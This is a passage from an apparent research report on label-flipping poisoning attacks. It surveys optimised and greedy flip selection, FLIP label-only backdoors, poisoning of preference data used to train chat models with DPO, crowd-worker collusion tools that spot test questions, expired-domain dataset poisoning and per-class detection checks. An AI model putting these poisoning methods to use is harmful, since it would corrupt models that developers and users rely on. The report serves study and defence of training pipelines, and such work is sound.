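| Nearest the boundary | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Alternating steps | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Tilting the boundary | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| Continuous labels | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| Growing clusters | 10.0% | 21.8% |

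On the curved data, the best attack raised the error by 19 points, compared with about 3 for random flips. The attacks beat random flips less reliably on the straight boundary, where the two older ones did no better than random. Xiao and colleagues then drew 500 training examples from each of five real datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the calculated attacks raised the error to almost 50%, about the level of guessing between two classes, while the simple rules barely reached 30%.

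In these tests, flipping the examples nearest the boundary did no better than flipping random ones, although it worked well in the example with ten rare members. In that example, all the flips came from one class and pushed the cut-off in the same direction. The 20 nearest examples in these tests could come from both classes, so the flips may have partly cancelled out.

Distance from the boundary also affects a support vector machine more than a classifier that only counts errors, because its loss grows the farther an example lies on the wrong side. A distant false label therefore shifts a straight boundary a lot. On the real datasets, flipping the farthest examples worked fairly well against straight boundaries but poorly against curved ones, which can bend around a distant example. An attacker who doesn't know the type of classifier therefore can't rely on a single rule about distance.

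### Greedy search

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a simpler method. The attacker flips one label, retrains the classifier, measures its loss on a separate set of correctly labelled examples, and restores the label. After trying every example, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the process to find the next. The attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function.

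A greedy search takes 1,810 rounds of training to choose 20 flips from 100 examples, whereas trying every possible set would take about 5 × 10²⁰. The greedy search would still need about 975,000 rounds to choose 98 flips in a dataset of 10,000.

A greedy search can miss the best set of flips because it ranks each flip by its immediate effect. In the example with ten rare members, the most damaging first flip is at 1, followed by 2 and then 3, for a total loss of 30 points. Flipping 3, 4 and 5 together would cause a loss of 50 points, but the search misses this set because none of the three flips does any harm by itself.

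Paudice and colleagues tested a linear classifier on tumour measurements, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, with 100 training examples for each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. They did not report the effect of random flips, so these figures do not show how much of the increase came from choosing which labels to flip. They expected the most harmful flips to be far from the decision boundary, where a flipped label differs from those of nearby examples, and proposed relabelling such examples to match their neighbours.

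### A linear programme for tabular data

Chang and colleagues developed FALFA, a faster attack for an attacker who knows the training data and the network's design. Like the 2012 attack, it looks for labels that the clean model would fit badly and the poisoned model would fit well. For a given pair of models, each label contributes separately to this goal, so choosing the flips becomes a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Here, the attacker scores every possible flip and takes the highest-scoring ones until the budget runs out. The attacker then retrains the poisoned model on the new labels and repeats the process, which took two rounds on average.

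With 10% of the labels flipped, FALFA lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points over the ten datasets, compared with 7.4 for the 2012 attack and 1.0 for random flips. The results varied widely between datasets. FALFA lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on one but only 2.3 on another, where the 2012 attack lowered it by 10.4. FALFA had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 22 seconds on data from a contraception survey while the 2012 attack took 406.

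Chosen flips can also be harder to notice than random ones. As random flips accumulate, the model's accuracy falls at a similar rate on the training labels and on test data. The flips chosen by FALFA and the 2012 attack form a pattern that the model can learn, so its accuracy on the training labels can hold steady or rise while its test accuracy falls. A developer who checks only training accuracy would then see no sign of the attack.

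None of the ten datasets had a rare class. The smallest class in any of them made up 23% of the examples.

### Imitating gradient attacks

In some distributed systems, each participant sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model. A dishonest participant who can send any gradient has great power to damage training. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied how much of this damage an attacker can do by changing only labels.

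In this threat model, the attacker sees the model's parameters and everyone's data, and can choose new flips for every pass through the data. On each pass, the attacker tries to turn the combined gradient as far as possible from the honest one. In logistic regression with labels of 0 and 1, each example contributes its label multiplied by a score, which the attacker can compute from the honest gradient. The attacker tries to minimize the sum of these contributions.

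An attacker who controlled less than 25% of the data could keep the classifier at the level of guessing. For the same number of flips, the attack worked better when the attacker controlled many examples and flipped a small fraction of them than when the attacker controlled few and flipped most. A larger pool gives the attacker more labels to choose from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not compare the attack with random flips.

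They state that their selection rule is optimal for each pass, but it isn't when the attacker can flip only some of the labels. The rule always picks the examples with the lowest scores. Suppose one example has a score of −1 and a label of 0, another has a score of 10 and a label of 1, and the attacker can flip only one. The rule flips the first label, which lowers the sum by 1, although flipping the second would lower it by 10.

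They also describe the work as the first evidence that label flips alone can make a model unusable. However, the attacks of Xiao and colleagues had already raised the error of support vector machines to almost 50% with a single fixed set of flips. An attacker who alters a label file once, before training, cannot choose new flips on every pass.

### FLIP: a backdoor made only of labels

FLIP installs a backdoor instead of lowering overall accuracy. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, who devised it, build the attack in three stages:

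1. The attacker trains a network in the usual way for a backdoor, on images stamped with the trigger and relabelled, and saves copies of it during training. This network is called the expert.
2. Starting from a saved copy, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the expert's images, including the stamped ones. The other uses clean versions of the same images with adjustable labels, which can be mixtures such as 60% truck and 40% deer. The attacker changes these labels to bring the two resulting networks closer together, and repeats this from many saved copies.
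3. The attacker converts the mixtures into ordinary labels, flipping those where a wrong class leads the true one by the most.

The method works because training data affect a network only by changing its weights. If clean images with false labels change the weights in the same way as stamped images, the developer's network follows the expert's training path and acquires the same backdoor. In practice, the match is only approximate, and the final conversion to ordinary labels makes it less accurate.

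The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-32 network. The attacker wanted trucks with the trigger to be classified as deer. The table gives averages over ten runs for three triggers: a faint wave pattern over the whole image, a small patch in each corner, and three altered pixels.

| Labels flipped | Share of dataset | Accuracy on clean images (wave) | Success, wave | Success, corner patches | Success, three pixels |
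|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave trigger, 1,000 flips made the attack succeed almost every time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. The success rate depended strongly on the trigger. When the trigger was three altered pixels, even 1,500 flips worked less than a third of the time. The success rate also depended on the network. With the wave trigger and 1,000 flips, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 48% on a VGG network.

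Jha and colleagues found that relabelling random trucks as deer required roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP. Flipping the images that most resembled the trigger worked no better than random choice. CIFAR-10's training set has only 5,000 trucks, so ten times FLIP's 500 flips would relabel all of them. A network trained on those labels would probably classify trucks as deer with or without the trigger. Flips chosen in these simple ways can damage a class, but they are a poor way to install a backdoor that leaves the class otherwise intact.

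The method doesn't require the flips to fall in one class. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of 1,500 flips were on trucks and that 1,209 of the 1,500 false labels were "deer". In a second attack, meant to turn dogs into cats, 1,416 flips were on dogs and 1,499 of the false labels were "cat". The search produced something close to flipping one class into another, but it selected which members to flip and included some images from other classes.

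FLIP works best when the attacker knows the training images and the network, though it can still succeed when the attacker is wrong about some of this. With 1,500 flips designed for a ResNet-32, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18. Success fell to 40% when the developer took a large pretrained network of another type and trained only its last layer. Knowing only part of the training images weakened the attack more than guessing the wrong network design, which suggests that which flips work depends mostly on the data and the trigger.

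Dey and Islam reproduced the result for the wave trigger, with 99.7% success. For the patch trigger they measured only 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. Their patch changed nine pixels, while Jha and colleagues describe changing nine pixels in each of the four corners, so the triggers may have differed. Dey and Islam also found that auditing the labels before training can remove much of the backdoor.

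Attackers have more freedom when a developer trains a network on another model's predictions, a practice called distillation. Those predictions are already mixtures of classes, so the attacker can skip the conversion to ordinary labels, which makes the attack stronger. An ordinary backdoor does not spread through distillation. When Jha and colleagues trained a student on the predictions of a teacher whose backdoor worked 99.9% of the time, the student responded to the trigger only 0.2% of the time.

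### Flipping preference labels

Developers train chat models on preference data, in which each example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer a person preferred. The label has two classes, "first answer better" and "second answer better", usually written +1 and −1. Flipping the label reverses the recorded preference and leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged.

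Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these comparisons. It makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference version of the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified case in which the chance of each answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a comparison then changes the gradient by

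c × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer),

where c is a setting that controls how strongly DPO responds to preferences.

This change does not depend on the current state of the model, so the attacker can choose a target model, calculate the total gradient change that would produce it, and look for comparisons whose individual changes add up to that total. Finding the smallest such set is still NP-hard in general, but the attacker no longer has to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate set.

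The formula also gives a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues limit the features of each answer to a length of 1, so one flip can change the gradient by at most 2c. An attacker who needs a total change of size G must therefore flip at least G / (2c) labels. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions, based on the lengths and directions of the changes from individual flips, under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

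This bound helps show whether the number of flips or their share matters. G is a sum over the clean comparisons, so a dataset with ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would need about ten times as many flips for the same target. But if the attacker wants to change only the answers about one rarely mentioned medicine, and those answers have features that no others share, comparisons about other subjects would add nothing to G. The minimum number of flips would then depend only on the number of comparisons about the medicine. This follows from the simplified model, and the experiments did not test it.

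Those experiments were small, and they favoured the attacker because the target was always reachable. Yang and colleagues picked a hidden set of flips from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, calculated the model those flips would produce, and set it as the target. They then checked whether their methods could find the hidden set. In the test that used both methods, each found all seven hidden flips among 50 comparisons. The resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. They did not compare this result with random flips.

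In October 2026 the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, turned to defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They write each comparison as an ordered pair, with the preferred answer first, and the attacker swaps the answers in at most K pairs. The size of the resulting change in the gradient depends on how much the answers' features differ, so anyone with the data can calculate it before training. An attacker with no particular target can swap the answers in the pairs with the largest changes, and a defender can remove or down-weight the same pairs.

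Their main tests swapped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs (30%), which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. That rate is also much higher than in an attack on a rare group, where the overall flip rate may be well below 1%.

### Does calculation still help against a small group?

None of these studies compared random and calculated flips within a rare class, but majority voting gives a rough idea of what an attacker could gain by calculating. In the running example, 20 random flips change only a tenth of the 200 rare labels, and they do almost no harm if the classes do not overlap and the data are plentiful. If the attacker concentrates them, the same 20 flips can outnumber the correct labels in a region of up to 39 rare examples, nearly a fifth of the class. To do this, the attacker has to know which examples the classifier treats as similar.

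Choosing labels carefully gains an attacker little when flipping them without careful selection already works, as it may have in Dahme's attack. The advantage of careful selection also shrinks when a network memorises individual examples, because each false label then does harm regardless of where it is in the data.

Calculating which labels to flip could matter more where plain flips fail, as they did in the smallest groups that Gupta and colleagues attacked. An attacker who searches the whole dataset could also flip examples outside the group that share its features, just as FLIP flipped images that were not trucks. This might take many more flips, and the damage would probably spread beyond the group.

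Groups differed widely in how vulnerable they were in the experiments of Rose and colleagues, so an attacker who doesn't mind which group fails might gain more by finding a vulnerable group than by refining the choice of flips in a resistant one.

The search takes little computation when the class is small. Trying every set of three flips takes 120 rounds of training for a class of ten and about 1.3 million for a class of 200, although the greedy search needs fewer than 600 for the larger class. The attacker also needs a good copy of the training data and a fair guess at the developer's model, which are harder to get than the computation and aren't needed to relabel trucks at random.

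## How do false labels enter crowd-sourced and open datasets?

To flip labels, an attacker needs access to the people, organisations or files that supply them. Many labels come from paid online workers, others come from users who report unwanted messages, and some organisations copy labels from one another. Anyone who downloads an open dataset also relies on the label files and websites behind it. Attackers have tried to exploit user reports and shared antivirus data. For paid labelling and web datasets, the evidence in this report comes from simulations and demonstrations.

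### A minority of workers can control much of a rare class

Developers often buy labels through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which hand out small tasks to large numbers of people. Several workers label each item, and the majority answer becomes the label.

Suppose 30% of the workers collude, each item goes to three workers at random, and everyone outside the group answers correctly. The colluders decide an item's label when they cast at least two of its three votes, which happens with probability

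3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

If malicious annotators lied about every example, 21.6% of all labels would be wrong, and the developer would find errors in almost any sample. If they lied only about a class that makes up 1% of the data, 21.6% of that class's labels would still be wrong, but only about 0.2% of all labels would be. A developer who rechecked 500 random labels would then find about one error.

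The within-class flip rate does not depend on the size of the class. It depends on the colluders' share of the workforce and on the number of votes per item:

| Colluders among the workers | 3 votes per item | 5 votes per item | 9 votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

One person can pose as a group of colluding workers. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who create many fake accounts, each of which votes as a separate worker.

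Random assignment limits the attack. By the formula for random flips, flipping 21.6% of a class's labels raises the decision threshold only from 0.5 to 0.64, so a classifier with plenty of data would lose little. The colluders also can't easily concentrate their flips. If they lied only about trucks recorded in rain, they would still control just 21.6% of those labels on average, too few to outnumber the correct ones. But if the dataset contains only one example of some kind, its label is the only evidence about that kind and has a 21.6% chance of being false.

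### Test questions seldom include rare items

Platforms check workers with gold questions, which are hidden test questions whose answers the developer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that these are still in common use and proposes choosing them for preference data by picking comparisons where the better answer is highly certain.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 items would then answer 20 test questions. If the developer draws these at random from data in which 1% of items belong to a rare class, the chance that none of the 20 comes from that class is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

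Even when a rare item appears among the test questions, the colluder is likely to pass. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) reports that Figure Eight, a large crowdsourcing platform, required workers by default to get 70% of the test questions right. A colluder who lies only about one rare item out of 20 scores 95%. To fail, the colluder would have to get at least seven rare items, which is practically impossible when questions are drawn at random.

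A developer can instead spread the test questions evenly over the possible answers, which Checco and colleagues list among the features of a good test set. With two classes, half the questions would then be rare items, and a colluder who lied about all of them would score 50% and fail. With ten classes, only two of the 20 would come from the rare class, so the colluder would score 90% and pass. Scoring each class separately would help, but two questions are very few to judge by, since an honest worker who is right 80% of the time would miss at least one of them 36% of the time.

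When there are two classes, balanced tests also make it very hard for colluders to mislabel the rare class unless they can tell the tests apart from the real items. Suppose each page contains nine real items, 1% of them rare, and one test question, which is a rare item half the time. About 85% of the rare items a worker sees are then test questions.

### Colluders can work out which questions are tests

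Checco and colleagues designed a tool that does this. It exploits the fact that test questions are expensive to write, so a developer has few of them and shows them repeatedly:

1. Each colluder's browser converts every question on the page into a short code and sends it to a shared server. Similar questions produce similar codes, so small changes to a test question do not disguise it.
2. The server groups similar codes and counts how often each question has appeared.
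3. Once the counts separate into a frequent and an infrequent group, the server tells the colluders which questions are probably tests.

Workers can soon see each test question far more often than each ordinary one. In a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, 100 test questions and Figure Eight's default settings, each worker starts with a page of ten test questions, and each later page contains nine ordinary questions and one test question. After 50 workers have each completed two pages, a test question has appeared 5.5 times on average and an ordinary question 0.2 times.

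Checco and colleagues simulated the tool on records from two real jobs in which workers had classified political sentences. They assumed that every worker used the tool, spent time only on the questions it flagged, and guessed on any test question it missed. The workers' average accuracy on the test questions stayed above 70% in both jobs. With few test questions or few answers per question, workers could finish the first job in about a fifth of the time once the server had enough data. In the second job, they saved about half of their time.

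The assumption that everyone colludes matters because, by the researchers' reasoning, a colluding group that makes up 30% of the workforce knows no more at the end of the job than a fully colluding workforce would know 30% of the way through. If only 10% collude, the time saved is negligible.

In another experiment, 244 workers from 46 countries decided whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw a coloured box around every test question. These workers spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, their accuracy on unmarked questions was 92%, compared with 64% for workers who saw no boxes. When the boxes marked only some of the test questions, workers behaved much like those who saw no boxes.

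These workers knew they were in an experiment and had no reason to plant false labels. The study shows that colluders could identify test questions, which would let them answer those correctly and lie about the remaining rare items, but it does not show that anyone has done so. Showing the least-used test question each time made no significant difference in the simulation. Raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have made the tool less effective but added an estimated 54% to the cost of the job.

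### Rating workers can help a selective liar

A developer can give more weight to the votes of workers who seem reliable. Without known answers, the usual method is to estimate the labels from the votes, estimate each worker's reliability from those labels, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested eight ways of combining workers' votes, including plain majority voting, on two real datasets. In one, workers judged whether two product descriptions referred to the same item, with three answers for each of 8,315 questions. In the other, they judged whether tweets about companies were positive or negative, with 20 answers for each of 1,000 tweets. The researchers added simulated malicious workers, who made up as much as 60% of the workforce.

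When the malicious workers gave false labels on every task, most methods that rate workers were more accurate than majority voting as long as few workers were malicious. Once more than 40% to 50% of workers were malicious, the accuracy of these methods fell to zero, because they rated the malicious workers as reliable and everyone else as unreliable.

The ranking of the methods changed when the malicious workers lied only on a chosen set of questions (20% of the product comparisons or 10% of the tweets). Two methods that had resisted general lying now did worst on the targeted questions. The workers' honest answers earned them good ratings, so the methods also gave weight to their false ones. Overall accuracy rose as more of these workers joined, since most of their answers were correct. Workers who targeted more questions were easier to identify, so attackers did better with a small set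 of targets.

A neural network and a modified majority vote worked best against these workers who lied selectively. The modified vote gives less weight to workers whose answers have little support on disputed questions. Collecting more answers per question also helped, as expected from the voting arithmetic.

This experiment targeted sets of questions rather than a whole class, which could matter because the two methods that failed estimate a separate error rate for each class. In principle, they could detect a worker who is reliable on common items and always wrong on rare ones. But workers on the product task gave an average of 141 answers each. If the rare class made up 1% of items, an average worker would label only one or two of them, far too few to estimate an error rate.

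Tahmasebian and colleagues also varied the class balance in artificial data with malicious workers who always lied. Majority voting and its variants produced worse F1 scores as the imbalance grew, while the other methods were largely unaffected. The common class never made up more than 90% of the items, so the test did not cover very rare classes.

An attacker who knows everyone else's answers and the method for combining them can do more damage by calculating which answers to give than by simply lying, but few attackers would have that much information. When there were few malicious workers, simple lying did more harm to targeted questions, because the calculated attack gave up some of its effect to keep those workers' ratings high.

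### Honest mistakes outnumber planted ones

Honest workers make many mistakes too. Their average reliability was 79% on the product comparisons and 80% on the tweets. In the review experiment, workers without the coloured boxes averaged 79% per page. These figures are for single answers to fairly difficult questions. The error rate of a finished dataset also depends on how the developer combines the answers.

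If every worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three workers gives the wrong label for 10.4% of items. Voting removes fewer errors when workers find the same items difficult, as they often do.

Suppose honest annotators vote on the labels of 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, and the vote is wrong for about 10.4% of each class. About 90 rare items are labeled correctly, but about 1,030 common items are also labeled rare, so roughly 92% of the "rare" labels are wrong. With unlimited data, equal error rates in the two classes leave the decision threshold at 0.5, but these errors can do serious harm without any attacker if the dataset is small or if weights magnify the "rare" labels.

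Honest errors also make colluders more effective, because a colluder and one mistaken worker can outvote a correct one. If 30% of workers always lie about rare items and the rest are right 80% of the time, the probability that a vote on a rare item is wrong is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A majority of three then mislabels 41% of rare items, up from 10.4% before the attack, and the decision threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

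The colluders add about 31 false labels to the roughly 1,040 that honest voting would have produced. A developer who expected an error rate of about 10% would see it rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Spammers who report spam as legitimate mail

Email services let users correct the spam filter by marking a message as spam or not spam. These reports become training labels, and anyone with an account can submit false ones.

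*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail, Google's email service, as "not spam". Google recorded at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is a confirmed case of attackers submitting false labels to a working system, but Bursztein does not say how many reports they sent, what fraction of the training data these made up, or whether the filter got worse.

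It is also unclear from the account which class was rarer in Gmail's training data. But a spammer may only need the filter to misclassify one campaign, not spam in general. Suppose 2,000 people report a campaign as spam and the spammer's accounts submit 3,000 reports that it is legitimate. The false reports are then 60% of the labels for that campaign, even if the service receives billions of other reports. If the filter treated the campaign as a separate group and weighed all reports equally, it would learn that the campaign is legitimate.

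Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, which would weaken such an attack. Users can also do the opposite and report legitimate content as abusive to harm a competitor or take revenge. In a related case in 2017, which involved ratings rather than class labels, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews for the CNN app.

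### Antivirus companies copied false labels

Antivirus companies label files as malicious or clean and share much of their information. The website VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through many companies' scanners and shares suspicious files and verdicts with the industry. If one company copies another's verdict without checking it, a false label can spread.

*On the way to better testing*, an article on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes a 2009 test by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to mark it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

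Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in January 2010. Its researchers created 20 clean files, marked ten as malicious, and uploaded all 20 several times. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely marked files, with up to 14 companies involved. Securelist does not give the results for the ten unmarked files, which would have shown how often scanners flagged such files without a label to copy. It acknowledges that some of the false alarms probably came from scanners that were too quick to flag unfamiliar files.

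The figure of 14 also makes the copying look more uniform than it was. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by the rival company ESET, notes that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. At least one company called them "suspicious" instead of malicious, and only in its online scanner. The article also cites a report that at least two scanners later flagged a new harmless program built with the same software and settings. The false labels may therefore have affected files that nobody had labelled.

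An accidental case from March 2010 is stronger evidence of copying. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* describes a harmless file that the company had made to test its own product. Kaspersky Lab wrongly identified it as Bredolab, a family of malicious software. Within days other scanners flagged it too, many under the same name. Scanners that flagged the file only because it was unusual would have been unlikely to give it the same wrong name.

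Files were sometimes falsely labeled as malicious even when the submitter had described them correctly. Boris Sharov, the head of the antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent a testing laboratory two harmless files and told it they were clean. He said that seven products flagged the files as malicious at first, that half of the products did a week later, and that Dr.Web itself never did.

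After the 2010 experiment, researchers from Kaspersky Lab and ESET published a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false alarms can pass from one company to another and bias the tests that compare antivirus products.

### Doctored files and an unproven accusation

Two years later, someone carried out a real attack on the same system. According to the company's account in Eugene Kaspersky's *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), its laboratory received several dozen altered copies of genuine program files through VirusTotal and similar channels over several months in 2012. Someone had inserted malicious code into them, apparently where automatic systems would look for it. The original files came from the gaming platform Steam, the Russian company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging program QQ.

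The laboratory recorded the doctored copies as malicious. When the genuine companies released updates, Kaspersky Lab's software flagged those as malicious too, because they were very similar to the doctored copies in its database. These false alarms occurred in November 2012.

Other companies reported similar attacks. Dennis Batchelder, who directed antivirus research at Microsoft, told Reuters that in March 2013 Microsoft's software quarantined harmless printer code on many customers' computers. He took about six hours to trace the problem to a doctored copy of a legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found hundreds and eventually thousands of altered files. Avast found doctored network drivers, and a former AVG executive described about four waves of bad samples a year for roughly four years.

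In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had secretly induced false alarms in rival products for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Eugene Kaspersky pointed out that the company had also been a victim. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on the printer code, and antivirus companies that met privately in 2013 had not identified a culprit.

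In a later article, Reuters described 2009 emails, attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, that discussed using false alarms against AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine, and Reuters noted that they did not confirm an attack on AVG. Reuters also reported an anonymous expert's claim that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of its verdicts in China in the early 2000s so that a competitor would copy them. If true, this would be much closer to plain label flipping than the doctored files were, because the labels themselves would have been false. But the claim remains unproven, and the company denies any campaign of this kind.

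### Altering an open dataset

Open datasets often store labels in a separate file from the examples. Someone who can edit the label file, or who republishes a copy of the dataset, can flip labels without touching the examples. Someone who downloads the copy has no simple way to notice 98 flipped labels among 10,000 unless the maintainer publishes a signature or a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes whenever the file does) for the label file. Hashes of the examples would not help, because the examples are unchanged.

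Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker can exploit this. Some of the addresses use expired domain names. An attacker can buy one of these names and serve a different image at the old address, while the caption in the dataset stays the same.

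"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 a year spent on expired domains would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset it priced. That is roughly 40,000 of the about 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers bought several domains to monitor requests, without serving any poisoned images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

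An attacker can also create a mismatched pair by buying a web address listed in a dataset and replacing the picture it serves. Strictly speaking, this is not label flipping, because the attacker changes the example and leaves its label alone. To make a model mistake trucks for cars, an attacker could buy an address captioned "car" and serve a picture of a truck. Like other attacks that only add false examples, this usually takes more of them than relabelling trucks does. The attacker could also reduce the number of genuine trucks by buying addresses captioned "truck" and replacing their pictures.

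A rare class could be particularly exposed. Suppose a dataset of 400 million images has 200 pictures of an unusual bird, half of them from one enthusiast's abandoned website. An attacker who bought that domain would control half the class but only 0.000025% of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can choose domains by the captions of the images they host, but they did not measure how concentrated rare classes are on individual domains.

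"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker could have controlled those images for $1,000. A model trained on the altered copy to match images with text gave a chosen image the wrong class 60% of the time. A similar attack made a filter classify a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images, so they do not show how many replacements would make a model fail on a whole rare class.

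Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched only two datasets. In one, which has 3.3 million images, a single domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but it was serving advertisements. They found no suspicious domain in the other, LAION-400M, though they could have missed small changes to images there. Six datasets have since published hashes of their images, although in the 3.3-million-image dataset only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.

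False labels can also enter datasets through editable websites. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. The program copies articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore make a false edit just before the article was copied.

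"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that well-timed edits could get into a Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate considers only timing, not blocked accounts or limits on editing, and the researchers made no edits themselves. Among the other language editions studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Editors may take longer to correct less active articles, so labels drawn from pages on obscure subjects could be easier to falsify than those from popular ones.

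### Have confirmed attacks targeted rare classes?

None of the confirmed attacks described here is known to have targeted a rare class with plain label flips. The spammers submitted false labels, but Google's account does not show that they chose a rare class. The doctored antivirus files affected very small groups of inputs, such as versions of the Steam program, but these groups belonged to the large class of clean software. The doctored copies were also correctly labeled "malicious", because they contained malicious code.

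The antivirus case still shows how little poisoned data an attack on a small group may need. ESET wrote in 2010 that a virus laboratory received tens of thousands of samples a day. At 10,000 a day, 50 doctored files would be less than 0.01% of three months' samples.

It also shows why even the share of false labels within the group may not matter in some systems. By Eugene Kaspersky's account, the software flagged any file that closely resembled an entry in its database of malicious files. Such a system does not weigh that match against the genuine versions of the same program, so one convincing doctored copy could be enough to get the real program flagged, however many clean copies the company had on file.

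## How can flipped labels be detected?

A developer who suspects that someone has flipped training labels can test the trained model for damage or search the data for false labels. Both are harder for a rare class. It has few test examples, so its measured recall can be low by chance, and its correctly labelled examples can look as out of place as mislabelled examples from a common class.

### Testing each class separately

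The simplest check is to compute recall for each class. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it barely falls when a rare class fails. Dahme recommends examining per-class F1 scores and the confusion matrix after every training run. In the truck attack, the matrix would have shown about 37 of 39 test trucks in the "car" column. Dahme notes that this check can miss a backdoor, since the network may still classify ordinary test examples correctly.

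Classifiers often do badly on rare classes even without an attack, so low recall alone does not reveal one. The developer needs an earlier recall figure for comparison, and enough rare test examples to tell a real fall from bad luck. If the true recall is 90% and the test set has ten rare examples, the classifier will recognise seven or fewer of them 7% of the time.

The table shows the effect of using more test examples. In each row, the alarm threshold gives a false alarm about 7% of the time when recall is still 90%.

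| Rare test examples | Raise an alarm if the classifier recognises | Chance of an alarm if recall has fallen to 75% | Chance of an alarm if recall has fallen to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 47% | 95% |
| 30 | 24 or fewer | 80% | more than 99% |
| 100 | 85 or fewer | more than 99% | more than 99% |

Ten test examples of a rare class are enough to detect a collapse in recall but not a moderate drop. If the class makes up 2% of the data, a random test set needs about 5,000 examples to include 100 from that class. The developer can also collect extra rare examples just for testing, since recall for a class does not depend on the mix of classes in the test set.

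Checking many rare classes at once produces more false alarms. With 20 classes and ten test examples of each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%. Raising an alarm only when five or fewer of a class's ten examples are classified correctly would cut this to 3%, but would catch a fall in accuracy to 50% only 62% of the time.

A confusion matrix also has no row for a group inside a class. If a classifier fails on all members of a group that makes up 1% of the common class, the recall of that class falls by only one percentage point. To notice the failure, the developer would have to know about the group and test it separately.

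### When the test labels are false too

These checks assume the test labels are correct. If the attacker has also flipped some of those, the effect on measured recall depends on which ones.

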